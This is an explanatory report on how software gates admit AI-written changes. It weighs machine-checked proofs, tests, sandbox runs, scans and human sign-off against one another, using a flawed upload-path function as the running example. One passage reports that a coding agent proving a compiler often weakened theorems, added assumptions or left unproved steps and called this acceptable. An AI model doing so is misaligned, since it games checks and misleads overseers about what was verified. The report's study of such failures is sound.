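# Evidence for admitting AI-generated software changes: proofs, tests, sandbox runs, vulnerability scans and human approval

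## What is decided when a software change is admitted?

Software teams keep a program's source code in a shared store, called a codebase or repository, and change it in small steps. A candidate change is an exact set of proposed edits. Admission is the decision, made by a person or software, to let a candidate change into a protected codebase or a running system. A gate is a rule, usually enforced by software, that blocks admission until stated evidence exists, such as a passing test run or a colleague's approval.

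These arrangements developed around human authors, but a large share of edits now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with limited human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the AI company's own system, Claude, had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Figures from elsewhere are lower and mostly older. Fortune (2026) cited Microsoft's chief executive, who in April 2025 gave a figure of about 30% for his company, and a study in *Science* that attributed to AI about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. These figures count different things, so they do not show a single trend. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work done, as Anthropic concedes about its own data.

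Counts of merged changes bear more directly on admission, because each merge is a decision to admit a change. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports about 2,500 merges a day into Anthropic's main repository in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. On a smaller scale, Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a software company whose daily count roughly doubled while it was trying to double its productivity with AI. If a gate wrongly admits one change in a thousand, it lets in two or three bad changes a day at 2,500 merges and thirty at 30,000, while people look closely at a shrinking share of the total.

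### From an agent's edit to a running system

A coding agent normally works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version untouched. It edits files, runs any tests the project has, and saves the result as one or more commits, each a fixed snapshot with its own identifier. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main branch, with the differences shown line by line. This triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the program and runs automated checks on the new version. Reviewers comment, the agent or its user pushes corrections, and CI runs again. Merging puts the edits into the main branch. Deployment, which may follow seconds or weeks later, puts the new version on the machines that people use.

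*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) traces this route at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. It ties 657 of the company's 786 merged pull requests to coding agents, by explicit markers or by inference. One pull request of roughly median size changed 922 lines, and each of its four change commits carried an agent marker. It passed the required check, which covered static checks and the test suite. A merge script then updated the branch with changes made to the main branch in the meantime, creating a new version. An engineer's account approved that version, the check passed on it, and the technical lead's account merged it 0.7 minutes later. The code still had to enter a second protected branch, production, through another pull request under the same rule before it could reach customers. A push to production deployed automatically.

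Bashi AI's rules required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing check before a change could enter the main branch, and again before it could enter production. But for about the first ten weeks of the repository, administrators could merge without approval, and only 103 of 391 merges had both pieces of evidence for the version that was merged. Enforcement stayed on from 3 October 2026, and all 263 merges into the main branch from then on had both. These counts exclude routine updates by a dependency bot.

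A gate also checks only the changes that cross the boundary it protects. On 14 October an agent at Bashi AI merged seven pull requests into one another's working branches in 58 seconds, six of them before the required check had started on their final versions. Nothing blocked these merges because the gate protected only the main branch and production. The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, then had to pass the gate as a whole. This design is reasonable, and Manji says it was intended, but it relies entirely on the last check.

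Companies place the boundary differently. Anthropic, Manji notes, moved its automated testing to the interval between merge and deployment, so evidence that elsewhere decides entry to the codebase there decides entry to the running system. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does more before the merge. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's own account, lists the steps:

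1. The authoring agent runs tests and builds, and another agent reviews the edits with a fresh context.
2. CI runs its required checks.
3. AI reviewers look for bugs, and a separate automated review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either blocks the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and sets how many people must approve.
5. A merge queue repeats the checks on the latest main branch with the change applied, because two changes can each pass alone and break the program together.
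6. Employees use the new version first. Wider release follows in stages, and the team can switch a feature off or roll a build back.

The last step matters to the admission decision because a mistake that a team can undo in a minute does less harm than one it cannot undo. But merging and deploying only carry out a decision, which can be made earlier. The prototype in *Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) keeps admission, merging and deployment separate. It records whether a proposal has been admitted, on what evidence and on whose authority, and leaves merging and deployment to other systems.

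### An upload function with one flaw

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that saves users' uploads under the directory `/srv/up`. The user supplies a file name, and the function works out where the file should go. The agent submits this:

```python
BASE = "/srv/up"

def upload_path(name):
    path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
    if not path.startswith(BASE):
        raise ValueError("outside the upload directory")
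    return path
```

The function joins the base directory to the name, then normalises the path by resolving any `..` (an instruction to go up one directory). It accepts the result if the text begins with `/srv/up`. An ordinary name such as `photo.jpg` gives `/srv/up/photo.jpg`, which the function correctly accepts. The hostile name `../../etc/passwd` gives `/etc/passwd`, a system file outside the upload directory, and the function rejects it.

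Now suppose the server also has a directory called `/srv/up-private`. The name `../up-private/key` gives the path `/srv/up-private/key`. The function compares strings rather than directories, so it accepts this path, which begins with the same seven characters as the base directory. A user can then write a file into a directory that uploads should never reach.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

Merging the upload function would be a false admission: an unsafe change gets in. The opposite error is a false rejection, where a gate keeps out a sound change. Adding checks tends to reduce false admissions and increase false rejections, because every extra check is one more thing that can fail for reasons unrelated to the change. At Bashi AI, on 1 October, one test depended on the calendar date and was failing on the main branch itself. A gate that enforced it would have held up every change that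 day, good or bad. (Enforcement happened to be off, a merge script misread the result, and four changes went in with a record that they had passed.)

False admissions show up as reverts, merges that a team later undoes, and as incidents such as outages and break-ins, but only if somebody notices the problem. For example, nobody would revert the upload function until someone tried a name like `../up-private/key` and someone else found out. Reverting the code would not restore a key that an intruder had already overwritten. False rejections are even harder to count because nobody learns how the excluded change would have behaved, but a team can measure delay and rework.

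The Claude Code team tries to reduce both errors at once. It tracks the number of approvals and comments on each pull request and the time spent waiting for a person, and watches revert and incident rates for signs that it has cut too much review. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports Anthropic's result: from June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share reverted fell by more than 40%. That is a good sign, but if merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth. The figure also counts only the errors that someone found. Anthropic sells agents for this kind of review and approval as Claude Ship, and warns customers that the service "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's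 new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

### The claims inside "safe to admit"

Someone who calls a software change safe to admit is making at least five claims about it: that it does what the requester asked, breaks nothing else, opens no security hole, contains nothing malicious, and can be maintained afterwards by people or other agents. Any one of these claims can be false while the other four are true.

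A request is often less definite than it looks. Wang and colleagues imagine a developer who tells several agents to make slow tools "asynchronous without breaking existing assistants". One agent makes the tool return a job number at once. Another changes the label but leaves the program waiting as before, and a third makes the calling program rely on a message sent when the job ends. Each change passes its own tests, but when they are put into service together, they use conflicting definitions of when a job is complete. The conflict arises because the request had several readings and nobody had chosen one, not because any agent made a plain coding error. The example also shows why "breaks nothing else" is a separate claim, since it concerns programs outside the edits under review.

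A change can also work correctly and still be insecure. In another of their scenarios, an agent adds a connector to an outside service and, for convenience, reuses an access token that is valid for the whole workspace. The connector works, and the tests pass because their stand-in for the permission system approves every request. But the change gives agents access that the project had decided to withhold.

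Whether code is malicious depends on why its author wrote it. A programmer who wanted a way into `/srv/up-private` and one who overlooked the case might both write exactly the function above, and the damage would be the same. The author's intent still matters when judging how far to trust their other changes and whether they shaped this one to get past the checks.

Maintainability concerns how easily engineers can work on the code later. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff, though not all, judged Claude's code worse than human-written code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. These are opinions from employees of the company that makes Claude. A revert rate would not settle the question either, because code that is hard to follow causes harm slowly.

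Judged against this list, the upload function is short and readable, breaks nothing, and puts ordinary uploads where they should go, but it opens a security hole. It may also fail to do what the developer asked, depending on whether "under `/srv/up`" was meant to exclude everywhere else. The developer surely assumed that it was, but may never have written it down. A reviewer who checked only whether the function works would correctly find that it does, and approve it. GitHub would then store the approval's account, version, status and time, but it has no field for which of the five claims the reviewer had considered.

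### Five kinds of evidence

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that the code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. A program verifies each step of the argument. A passing test suite shows that the code gave the expected results on the inputs tested. A sandbox run executes the change in an isolated environment and collects telemetry, such as which files the program opened and which network connections it made. A vulnerability scan searches for known kinds of weakness, usually by static analysis, which examines code without running it. Human approval, or sign-off, is a person's recorded judgement that the change should be admitted.

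AI reviewers do some of the work of a scanner and some of the work of a human reviewer, so they do not fit neatly under any of these. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet-infrastructure company's system, which sends each proposed change to as many as seven AI reviewers specialising in areas such as security, performance and documentation. The system approves clean changes and blocks those with serious problems, but approval from such a system should not count as a person's.

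The table shows how the five kinds of evidence relate to the five claims. An entry means that the evidence can raise or lower confidence in the claim under the given condition, not that it establishes the claim.

| Evidence | Does what was asked | Breaks nothing else | Opens no security hole | Contains nothing malicious | Can be maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | If the specification captures the request | For behaviour the specification covers | For security properties it states | Only for harmful behaviour it rules out | Little |
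| Passing tests | On the inputs tried | Where existing tests cover the affected code | For attacks the tests attempt | Rarely | Indirectly, by exposing later breakage |
| Sandbox run | For effects visible in the run | For disturbances visible in the run | For unsafe actions that occur | For harmful actions that occur | No |
| Vulnerability scan | No | Little | For weaknesses the scanner can recognise | For known malicious code or packages | Little |
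| Human approval | If the reviewer knows the intent | If the reviewer knows the wider system | If the reviewer looks for the flaw | If the reviewer reads with suspicion | Yes, through direct judgement |

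## What does a machine-checked proof show?

A proof about a program starts from a written specification, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition describes the inputs that the proof covers, such as "the list is sorted", and the postcondition describes what must then be true of the output. A verifier is a program that works out what must hold for the code to meet its specification and tries to prove it, usually with an automatic solver. Dafny works this way, and so does Verus, which verifies Rust code. In Lean and Rocq, a person or an AI system writes much of the proof, and a small program called the proof checker, or kernel, checks the steps.

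Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and M(x) for the output of program M on input x. A successful proof then guarantees:

∀x (P(x) ⇒ Q(x, M(x)))

A machine-checked proof shows that for every input that meets the precondition P, the output meets the postcondition Q. Tests cannot guarantee this. But the guarantee depends on the correctness of the trusted base, which consists of the checker, the compiler, the description of the machine and its libraries, and every statement the proof assumes. The proof also does not establish whether P and Q express what the requester wanted.

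Suppose the agent that wrote the upload function also specifies that any path returned by `upload_path(name)` must start with `/srv/up`. This is easy to prove because the function checks exactly this condition before returning a path. A verifier would accept the proof, but the function would still allow uploads into `/srv/up-private`. The specification contains the same mistake as the code, so the proof cannot reveal it.

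A better specification splits the path into components, the names between the slashes, and requires the first two to be `srv` and `up`. The second component of `/srv/up-private/key` is `up-private`, so the proof fails and the gate rejects the change. Once the agent changes the code to compare components too, the proof succeeds. But this specification still covers only the text of the path. If `/srv/up` contains a symbolic link (an entry that redirects to another location) from `shared` to `/srv/up-private`, then `shared/key` passes and the upload again ends up in the private directory. The proof protects that directory only on a server without such links.

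### Proof as a condition of entry

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposed using proofs to decide whether a computer should run a program from an untrusted source. The receiving system publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may touch only the memory assigned to it. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver works out from the program what must be proved, then checks that the proof does so. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The receiver therefore does not need to trust the program's author, which makes the method attractive for AI-generated code. Finding a proof may be slow, but the supplier does that work, and the receiver can check the proof quickly.

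Linux applies a related rule to eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the kernel (here the core of the operating system) for jobs such as filtering network traffic. The kernel's own verifier checks each program without a proof from the supplier. It follows the program's possible paths, tracks the range of values that each register can hold, and rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access stays within bounds. It sometimes rejects safe programs because its analysis is too coarse, and developers then rewrite working code so that it passes.

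The eBPF verifier has also admitted unsafe programs. In the vulnerability CVE-2020-8835, it calculated the wrong bounds for some 32-bit operations, so an attacker could load an approved program that read and wrote kernel memory outside its limits. CVE-2021-3490 was a similar error in bitwise operations. In CVE-2023-2163, the verifier skipped paths that it wrongly treated as equivalent to ones it had already checked. All three vulnerabilities came from bugs in the software enforcing a sound admission rule.

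Both schemes apply one short safety policy to every program. But an ordinary pull request has its own purpose, so somebody has to write a specification for each change.

### Proofs for ordinary changes

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *SWE-PROOF* for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public Python projects. Each problem comes with a known fix and hidden tests. For each issue, AI agents wrote a formal specification, a version of the fix in a language that a verifier accepts, and whatever proof the verifier needed. The team did this for three verifiers: Nagini, which handles Python with type annotations; Velvet, which runs inside Lean; and Lean itself.

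In one issue, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires the tightest possible box around the plotted points, meaning that every point lies inside it and at least one point touches each side. The fix calls an existing function that returns the points. Proving that function and everything it calls correct would be a huge job, so the agent wrote an axiom, a statement that the proof takes as given. Under this axiom, the function returns exactly the original points, in order, when used in a certain mode. The proof covers the new code if the axiom is true.

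Every specification had to pass a series of checks. The verifier had to accept the fixed code, reject the original buggy code, and reject most copies of the fix in which a script had changed one operator. Proofs could not use placeholders for missing steps. AI auditors then tried to find correct code that the specification would reject and wrong code that it would accept. Another check rejected specifications that revealed the fix.

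The hardest part is connecting these formal objects to the real project. Ma and colleagues identify three boundaries that no proof crosses:

| Formal object | What it stands for | Evidence that the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the issue's author wanted | AI auditors write good and bad implementations, and the verifier must sort them correctly |
| Axiom | An existing function that the fix calls | Random and agent-written inputs run through the real function |
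| Verified implementation | The Python patch that the project would merge | At least 100,000 generated inputs, plus a step-by-step comparison by an AI auditor |

The last boundary matters most to a gate because the project merges the Python patch, not the text that the verifier checked. With Nagini, the two are close because removing the annotations leaves ordinary Python. For Velvet and Lean, the generated inputs ran through a Python translation that an agent had written, which Ma and colleagues call the weakest link in their guarantee.

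Some changes also contain nothing to prove. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the same method worked with all three verifiers for 242 of 266 Python tasks. It failed with all three for another 22, in most cases because the patch only renamed or moved code.

The team then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The last two rows below are averages over the three verifiers.

| What the model received | Patch passes hidden tests | Result under a stricter check |
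|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% when the patch must also survive new adversarial tests |
| The issue, a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% | 84.7% when the code must also verify against that specification |
| A verifier and the correct specification | 95.1% | 94.2% when the code must also verify against that specification |

The 26.8-point drop in the top row is a share of all 500 issues. As a share of the patches that had passed the tests, it is nearly a third, though Ma and colleagues describe it as about a quarter. The counterexamples came from additional tests written by an AI auditor, not from a verifier. The auditor treated the known fix as the right answer for every input, so some of the differences may concern behaviour that the issue did not specify. Even so, hidden tests clearly let through many patches that differ from the intended fix.

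Asking the model for a specification and a proof did not improve its patches. Giving it a correct specification raised the pass rate by 10 points. Telling it only which functions to change brought the rate to 88.2%, and the rest of the specification added the other 6.9 points. The agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the known fix and the hidden tests, neither of which exists when a team is deciding whether to admit a new change. The result therefore does not show that a team could reach 95% by demanding proofs.

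The paper also claims that only a formal specification closes the gap that tests leave. With a structured English specification, 97.8% of patches passed the hidden tests but only 80.0% passed the stricter check. The comparison with formal specifications is weaker than it looks, because a verifier did the stricter check for those, while an auditor searched for counterexamples for the English one.

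The main limit was the model's own specifications. When Ma and colleagues had it write specifications alone, only 56% passed an audit by three AI judges. The usual defect, which they call a lack of faithfulness, was that the specification covered too little of the behaviour the issue required, although what it did cover was mostly right.

Auditing the specification provides useful evidence about the patch. The specification failed the audit for 92.3% of patches that did not resolve the issue and 50.5% of those that did. Since about 85% of patches succeeded overall, a patch whose specification passes the audit would pass the hidden tests about 97% of the time. However, requiring specifications to pass the audit would also reject about half of the good patches.

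### Specifications that permit too much

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, offer a way to measure how much freedom a specification leaves. For each input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition permits. A specification is then:

- strong if some input meets the precondition and A(x) contains exactly one output for every such input;
- weak if A(x) contains more than one output for some such input;
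- vacuous if no input meets the precondition, so that every program satisfies it;
- infeasible if A(x) is empty for some input that meets the precondition, so that no program can satisfy it.

The definitions assume that a program always gives the same output for the same input.

One example is a function named `AddMinimumRungs`, which calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its specification was labelled strong in the benchmark it came from, but the postcondition requires only that the answer be at least zero. The DafnyCert tool replaced the function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified the replacement against the same specification. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462.

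Such a replacement, together with an input on which the two versions return different results, is a certificate of weakness that anyone can rerun. To certify strength, the tool calls the function twice on the same input and has Dafny prove from the specification alone that the results are equal. Silva and colleagues assembled certificates for 3,910 verified functions from two benchmarks, most of them automatically. They certified 3,323 of the specifications as weak, and their verdicts contradicted the benchmarks' labels for 638 functions (16.3%).

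Most of the errors were of the more dangerous kind, in which a weak specification is labelled strong. In one benchmark, an AI system had assigned the labels, and 252 of the 359 specifications it labelled strong in single-function files were weak (70.2%). In the other, people had assigned the labels. Of those 218 labels, 20 were disputed, and 19 of the 20 were on specifications labelled strong that turned out to be weak. Both benchmarks contain short exercises rather than industrial code, and longer specifications are presumably no easier to judge by eye.

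A weak specification is sometimes enough. The component specification for the upload function is weak because a function that returned `/srv/up/x` for every name, overwriting each upload with the next, would also satisfy it. It may be all that a reviewer needs as a security boundary, but it provides almost no assurance that uploads work. A strong specification can also be wrong. Silva and colleagues found one that permitted exactly one answer per input, but not the answer the task required.

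### Comparing the specification with the request

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification faithful if it accepts exactly the inputs and outputs that the request allows. They illustrate this with a request for the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that requires only that the number be at the returned position is too loose: for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts position 3, although the right answer, counting from zero, is 1. A specification whose precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before is too narrow, since it excludes this perfectly valid list. (They call a specification that accepts wrong outputs unsound, whereas Ma and colleagues call it incomplete, so the labels do not carry over between the papers.)

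Agarwal and colleagues turned specifications into runnable checks and ran them on data from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, including inputs that contestants devised to break one another's solutions. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed on 77.8% of 581 problems. Other leading models scored between 51.1% and 57.8%, and often failed to specify problems correctly that they could solve in ordinary code. Newer models may do better. An AI judge that read the specifications without running them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

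One possible reason is that the request primes the judge. Someone who has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting, and may not notice that it only requires the output to be in increasing order, which an empty list satisfies. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work between two models. One translates the specification into plain English without access to the request, and the other compares that translation with the request.

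On Dafny specifications, the two-step method scored 93.1%, averaging its success on faithful and unfaithful examples. A single model reading both texts scored 84.0%, and a single model given a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors scored 88.9%. Most of the two-step method's gain over the model with the list came from wrongly disputing fewer good specifications. All 182 unfaithful examples in the Dafny set passed Dafny's own verification. On Lean statements, the two-step method caught fewer bad ones than the model with the list (88.4% against 95.9%), so the simpler method might be preferable there if the main concern is false admissions. The two-step method's advantage also shrank to within a point with the strongest judge tested, in a variant where the judge also read the formal text.

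### Assumptions and missing steps

A proof can also succeed because its assumptions contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. If the upload function's precondition required a name both to contain a slash and to contain none, any claim about the result would be provable. A vacuity check looks for such contradictions. Silva and colleagues add the claim "false" at the end of a proof and reject the proof if Dafny accepts the claim. This catches many contradictions, but the solver may miss some.

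Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, replace a statement's conclusion with an arbitrary one and test whether the old proof still works. They added this check after a Lean statement about special mathematical functions passed a review of its meaning even though its assumptions contradicted each other. On a test set from their own project, 4.8% of the statements their combined checks accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 judging alone. But their checks also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5. These results are for mathematics, but software checks involve the same trade-off between false admissions and false rejections.

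Other assumptions are explicit. In Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier treat a statement as true without proof. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. Lean also lets an author declare new axioms. For these reasons, *AXLE* (2026), which describes a service for checking Lean proofs, warns that compiling is often too weak a test for AI-written proofs. The service's strict check compares the submitted theorem with a separate file that holds the intended statement, and rejects any axiom outside a list of three standard ones. A software gate needs to keep the specification separate in the same way, because if the coding agent can edit it in the same pull request as the code, the proof shows only that the two agree.

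Coding agents do take these shortcuts. Rinard supervised Claude Code while it wrote a compiler and its proofs in Lean (*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, 2026). When a proof became difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left a step as `sorry`, and argued that this was acceptable. A search for `sorry` immediately finds the unproved steps, but a reviewer can notice a weakened theorem only if they know what it was supposed to state.

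### What agents have proved

Rinard's compiler, Axon, is also strong evidence in favour of proof. Claude Code wrote all of it in 34 days, and Rinard did not read the verified code. The main theorem is that the compiled program can behave only in ways that the source program allows. Optimisations change often, and each one produces a certificate for the particular program it has transformed. A verified checker discards the result if the certificate fails, so the agent did not have to prove each optimisation correct. An optimisation can contain bugs without making the compiled program wrong, as long as the checker's proof holds.

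In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, Wang (2026) used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help complete proofs about an existing garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory. The old proof assumed that older objects never point to newer ones, but an extension to the collector allowed such pointers. Codex proposed replacing the assumption with the condition that the collector records every such pointer, and Wang accepted this after working through what it meant. The job took 59.3 hours of agent activity and 415 human prompts.

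Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the old assumption was still part of the specification linking the theorem to the C code. It was left over from the earlier human proof, not introduced by Codex. Wang concludes that people should review the theorem statements, definitions and assumptions, which are much shorter than the proofs. This is a good argument for using proofs as admission evidence, since a reviewer can leave thousands of lines of argument to the checker, but the reviewer must understand the statements well.

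Models' success rates on benchmark proof tasks vary with the size of the code. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, attempted Verus tasks with supplied specifications. It proved 76% of small programs, which average 32 lines per file, and 54% of tasks from real systems, which average 947. More recently, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94.2% on SWE-Proof with a supplied specification, but that benchmark verifies only the changed code and takes the rest of the repository as axioms.

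Lean (2026), the project behind the proof system of that name, reports that a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean, passed the library's test suite, and proved that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that left all data uncompressed would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles malformed files that no compressor produced.

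### Bugs beneath the proof

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for example where it read from the network or a disk. Some were in the specifications. Silva and colleagues report that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. The original code prevented repeated execution anyway, but Fonseca's team removed that protection with a small patch and the system still passed verification, so a gate that relied on the proof alone would have accepted the patch.

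Axon shows the same pattern. Ordinary testing revealed that the compiler was using a register that macOS reserves. The proof had not ruled this out because its model of the machine covered the processor but not the operating system's rules. A later study, *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026), ran 8,200 random assembly programs through the model and on a real machine, and 82% exposed a defect. All of these failures traced back to a few mistakes, some in the model and some in the unverified printer that writes out the final instructions. For example, the model reversed the order of negative floating-point numbers when comparing them, so the proofs assumed behavior that the real machine does not have.

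Random instruction sequences reach unusual cases far more often than ordinary programs do, so the 82% does not mean that Axon would miscompile most ordinary programs. Coding agents repaired five defects for about $19 at list prices, and the next 4,600 programs exposed no defects. Testing and proof worked well together here because the tests concentrated on the parts that the proof had to assume.

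The runtime, which supports a program while it runs, and the proof checker sit below the model and the printer. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified version of zlib with generated inputs and finding a buffer overflow, a write beyond the end of a block of memory, in Lean's runtime. Weissenbacher (2026) objected that such problems lay in unverified code, and quoted the post's finding that 105 million runs had produced no memory errors in the application. Both points are fair, because the proof held for the code it covered, but the server would run the application and the runtime together. The post also reported a way to make the program stop responding, which it attributed to a missing specification.

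Bugs in the proof checker are rarer and more serious, because they can make any theorem provable. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed on 28 July, that let a malicious program inside a proof file make the kernel accept a proof of "false". An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who found the Lean bug, showed that one file could exploit both it and a separate nanoda bug, which has since been fixed. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and let it display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. An agent trying to finish a proof is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but a gate that accepts proofs from strangers should still use patched versions and more than one checker. This makes a proof harder to forge but,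 as Kumar showed, not impossible.

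## What does a passing test suite show?

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. It exercises the real program along with the compiler, runtime and operating system, which a proof usually has to assume work correctly. It needs only an expected result for each input, not a formal specification. But it gives no direct evidence about inputs it doesn't cover, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try.

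The test oracle is the part of a test that determines whether the observed result is correct. It is often an assertion, a line that makes the test fail if a stated condition is false. Suppose the agent submits the upload function with two tests. One asserts that `photo.jpg` gives `/srv/up/photo.jpg`, and the other asserts that `../../etc/passwd` raises an error. Both pass, and because the second looks like a security test, a reviewer might well conclude that the agent had dealt with hostile names. But neither test tries a name that leads to `/srv/up-private`.

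### Kinds of test and their oracles

These two are unit tests, which check one small piece of code on its own. After the merge they also serve as regression tests, which a team reruns on every later change to check that existing behavior still works. Whoever writes them picks the inputs and the right answers by hand, so a case they overlooked in the code is likely to be missing from the tests too.

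A property-based test replaces the fixed examples with a general rule and a generator of inputs. For the upload function, the rule might be that every path it returns lies inside the directory `/srv/up`. A generator of random letter strings would almost never produce `../up-private/key`. A generator that creates sibling directories, such as `up-private` and `up2`, and file names leading into them will almost immediately make the function return a path outside `/srv/up`, and the test will fail. This works only if the test compares directories. Checking only that the path starts with `/srv/up` would hide the flaw, as it did in the proof.

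Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The second program, which might be the previous version or an established library, supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to work them out. However, a difference is not always an error. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that two correct versions can behave differently where the requirement allows more than one behaviour.

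Fuzz testing feeds a program large numbers of random or altered inputs and usually checks only that the program doesn't crash or hang. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further. A fuzzer could generate `../up-private/key` and still report nothing, because the upload function would return the wrong path without crashing or hanging.

A pass also depends on the harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the results. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment in automatically repairing the PHP interpreter, in which the patched interpreter was used in judging its own test results. Skipped tests and misread logs can also look like passes, so a gate should record the result of each test by name.

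### Code that ran and faults that tests noticed

Coverage is the share of a program's code that ran during the tests, usually counted in lines or branches. Mutation score is the share of deliberately added faults that made at least one test fail. To calculate it, a tool makes mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, and runs the tests on every copy.

Take five mutants of the upload function:

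1. One reverses the condition, so that it rejects good paths and accepts bad ones.
2. One does nothing where the original raises an error.
3. One returns the name that the user supplied instead of the full path.
4. One skips the step that resolves `..`.
5. One checks only that the path starts with `/srv`.

| Tests | Lines run | Mutants noticed | Finds the real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try `photo.jpg` and `../../etc/passwd`, ignoring all results and errors | 100% | 0 of 5 | No |
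| Try the same names and assert the right outcomes | 100% | 4 of 5 | No |
| Also assert that `../other/key` raises an error | 100% | 5 of 5 | No |

Coverage is the same in every row, even though the tests in the first row check nothing. The mutation score differs between rows. In the second row, the fifth mutant survives because no test tries a path that is under `/srv` but outside `/srv/up`, which is a real gap. The tests in the last row detect every mutant but still miss the flaw, because mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to the code as written, and this code was already wrong.

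### How many passes support a claim about failure?

If a tester draws inputs at random, a long run of passes supports a numerical claim. Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

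Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on a failure rate when no failures have been seen. After 3,000 passes without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of 3,000 passes in a row. Supporting a claim of 1 in a million takes three million passes without a failure. A service that handles a million uploads a day could meet the 1 in 1,000 bound and still misplace nearly a thousand of them.

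The rule holds only if the tester draws the inputs independently and in the same proportions as in real use. Someone could run the upload function on 3,000 names taken at random from last month's uploads, see no failures, and correctly conclude that it rarely fails for ordinary users. An attacker does not choose names at random, so the result does not show how often the function would fail under attack. Repeating one test 3,000 times would not meet the conditions either. Most test suites consist of hand-picked cases, so the rule cannot be used to calculate a failure rate from them, although one well-chosen case can reveal more than thousands of random ones.

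The oracle must also be correct, because the bound covers only failures that the oracle detects. The code must stay the same throughout testing. When an agent repairs a failure, it produces a different program, so the count of passing tests restarts from zero. The new tests need fresh inputs, because the agent has just adjusted the code to pass the old ones.

### Wrong changes that pass

Researchers in automated program repair call a patch plausible if it passes a given test suite, and correct only if it meets the requirement. Plausible but incorrect patches existed before coding agents, and Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they had but failed others.

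SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues used for their proofs, shows how large the gap can be for agents. Some of its hidden tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The rest are regression tests, which should pass both before and after the fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents and then strengthened the tests in two stages. The first stage traced which code each fix affected and added tests for the parts that no test had run. In the second, an AI model wrote plausible but wrong fixes, and the project added tests to distinguish them from the known correct fix.

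The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%) in the paper's detailed results, though its summary gives 19.71%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth. An initial set of generated tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not run raised this to 198, and adding tests against seeded faults, which are plausible wrong fixes, raised it to 251.

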